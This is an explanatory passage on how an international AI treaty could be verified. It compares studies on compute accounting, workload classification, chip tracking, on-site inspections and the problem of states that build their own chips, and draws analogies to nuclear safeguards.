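Workload classification uses signs such as power use and network traffic to identify the type of computing work being done. In one set of tests it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart expect classification from outside signs such as power use to be difficult against a well-resourced state.

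One proposal is to account for computing time. A data centre would record what its chips did, let inspectors verify the record, and show that any unexplained time was too little for a forbidden training run. This unexplained time is equivalent to unaccounted plutonium, and small errors matter for the same reason.

Suppose a data centre has 200,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second. If inspectors cannot account for 5% of the chips' time over a month, the unexplained work comes to about 10^25 calculations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A 5% error could therefore hide an entire regulated training run at a large site, even though it would be harmless at a small one.

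A developer could also split the work among many sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest models. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres. They suggest limiting the flow of data in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can run models for users but not contribute efficiently to a larger training run. That could work with existing technology but would require access to the site.

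### Where the verification studies disagree

Sastry and colleagues stressed that large computing installations are detectable. Scher and Thiergart think secret data centres may be hard to find and would rather track chips from the factory. Both can be right, because a state that openly trains frontier models needs huge, power-hungry sites, while a state that wants to break an agreement has a reason to use smaller ones, which makes tracking chips from the factory the safer way to monitor it.

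The studies also differ about how much is possible now. Baker's optimism in 2023 depended on preparations such as developing secure ways to verify chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. Three years later, Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are still the least developed. On-chip metering, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

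Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because inspectors could make up for much of the missing technology by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. This is technically convincing, but monitoring would then depend on the host government's continued consent, and Iran has shown how quickly inspectors can lose the ability to monitor a site when that consent ends. Remote checks built into the chips would still work if visits were banned, though a hostile government could disconnect the chips.

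Such checks also raise sovereignty problems. A state may fear that location software contains a hidden way to shut its chips down, much as Iran feared that inspectors' cameras had helped its enemies. In 2025 Nvidia denied that its products had such back doors, which it called "dangerous vulnerabilities" (Taipei Times, 2025). A buyer still has reason to worry if the US government can later change what the software must do.

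Ansari argues that chip security doesn't have to be perfect. A state with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protection on a few chips, but editing thousands one by one would be impractical. It would be enough if tampering left evidence that inspectors could find later, as a broken seal does. This argument is much weaker when a state makes its own chips, because the state could build a hidden flaw into a whole production run.

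### When a state builds its own machines

Nuclear safeguards don't depend on who made the equipment. Brazil and Japan developed their own centrifuges, and the IAEA inspects the plants that use them. Iran also builds its own, and inspectors could measure its enriched uranium until the attacks. Treaties gave inspectors access, so they did not need a foreign supplier's sales records.

Chip monitoring currently relies on those suppliers. ASML knows where its EUV machines are, Nvidia can put tracking software on its processors, and the US can place legal conditions on both companies' exports. None of this covers Huawei chips made by SMIC with Chinese memory, so outsiders can only estimate how many exist.

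A Chinese EUV industry would widen the gap. Outsiders would no longer know how many machines existed, just as they lost count of Iran's centrifuges when inspectors could no longer visit its workshops. Ansari estimates that chipmaking will stay concentrated enough to support hardware controls until sometime between 2032 and 2036. On the slower timetable, work on metering that started now would finish in 2034. But foreign governments already have no way to require metering on chips made in China.

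China could still agree to inspections, especially if it wanted the same access to American data centres. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments could expand later, because the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. Without an agreement, outsiders would have to rely on satellite images, electricity data, defectors and tests of chips bought on the open market. These would probably reveal a new fab, since it is far larger than a secret centrifuge hall, but they would give only a rough idea of how many AI chips it made.
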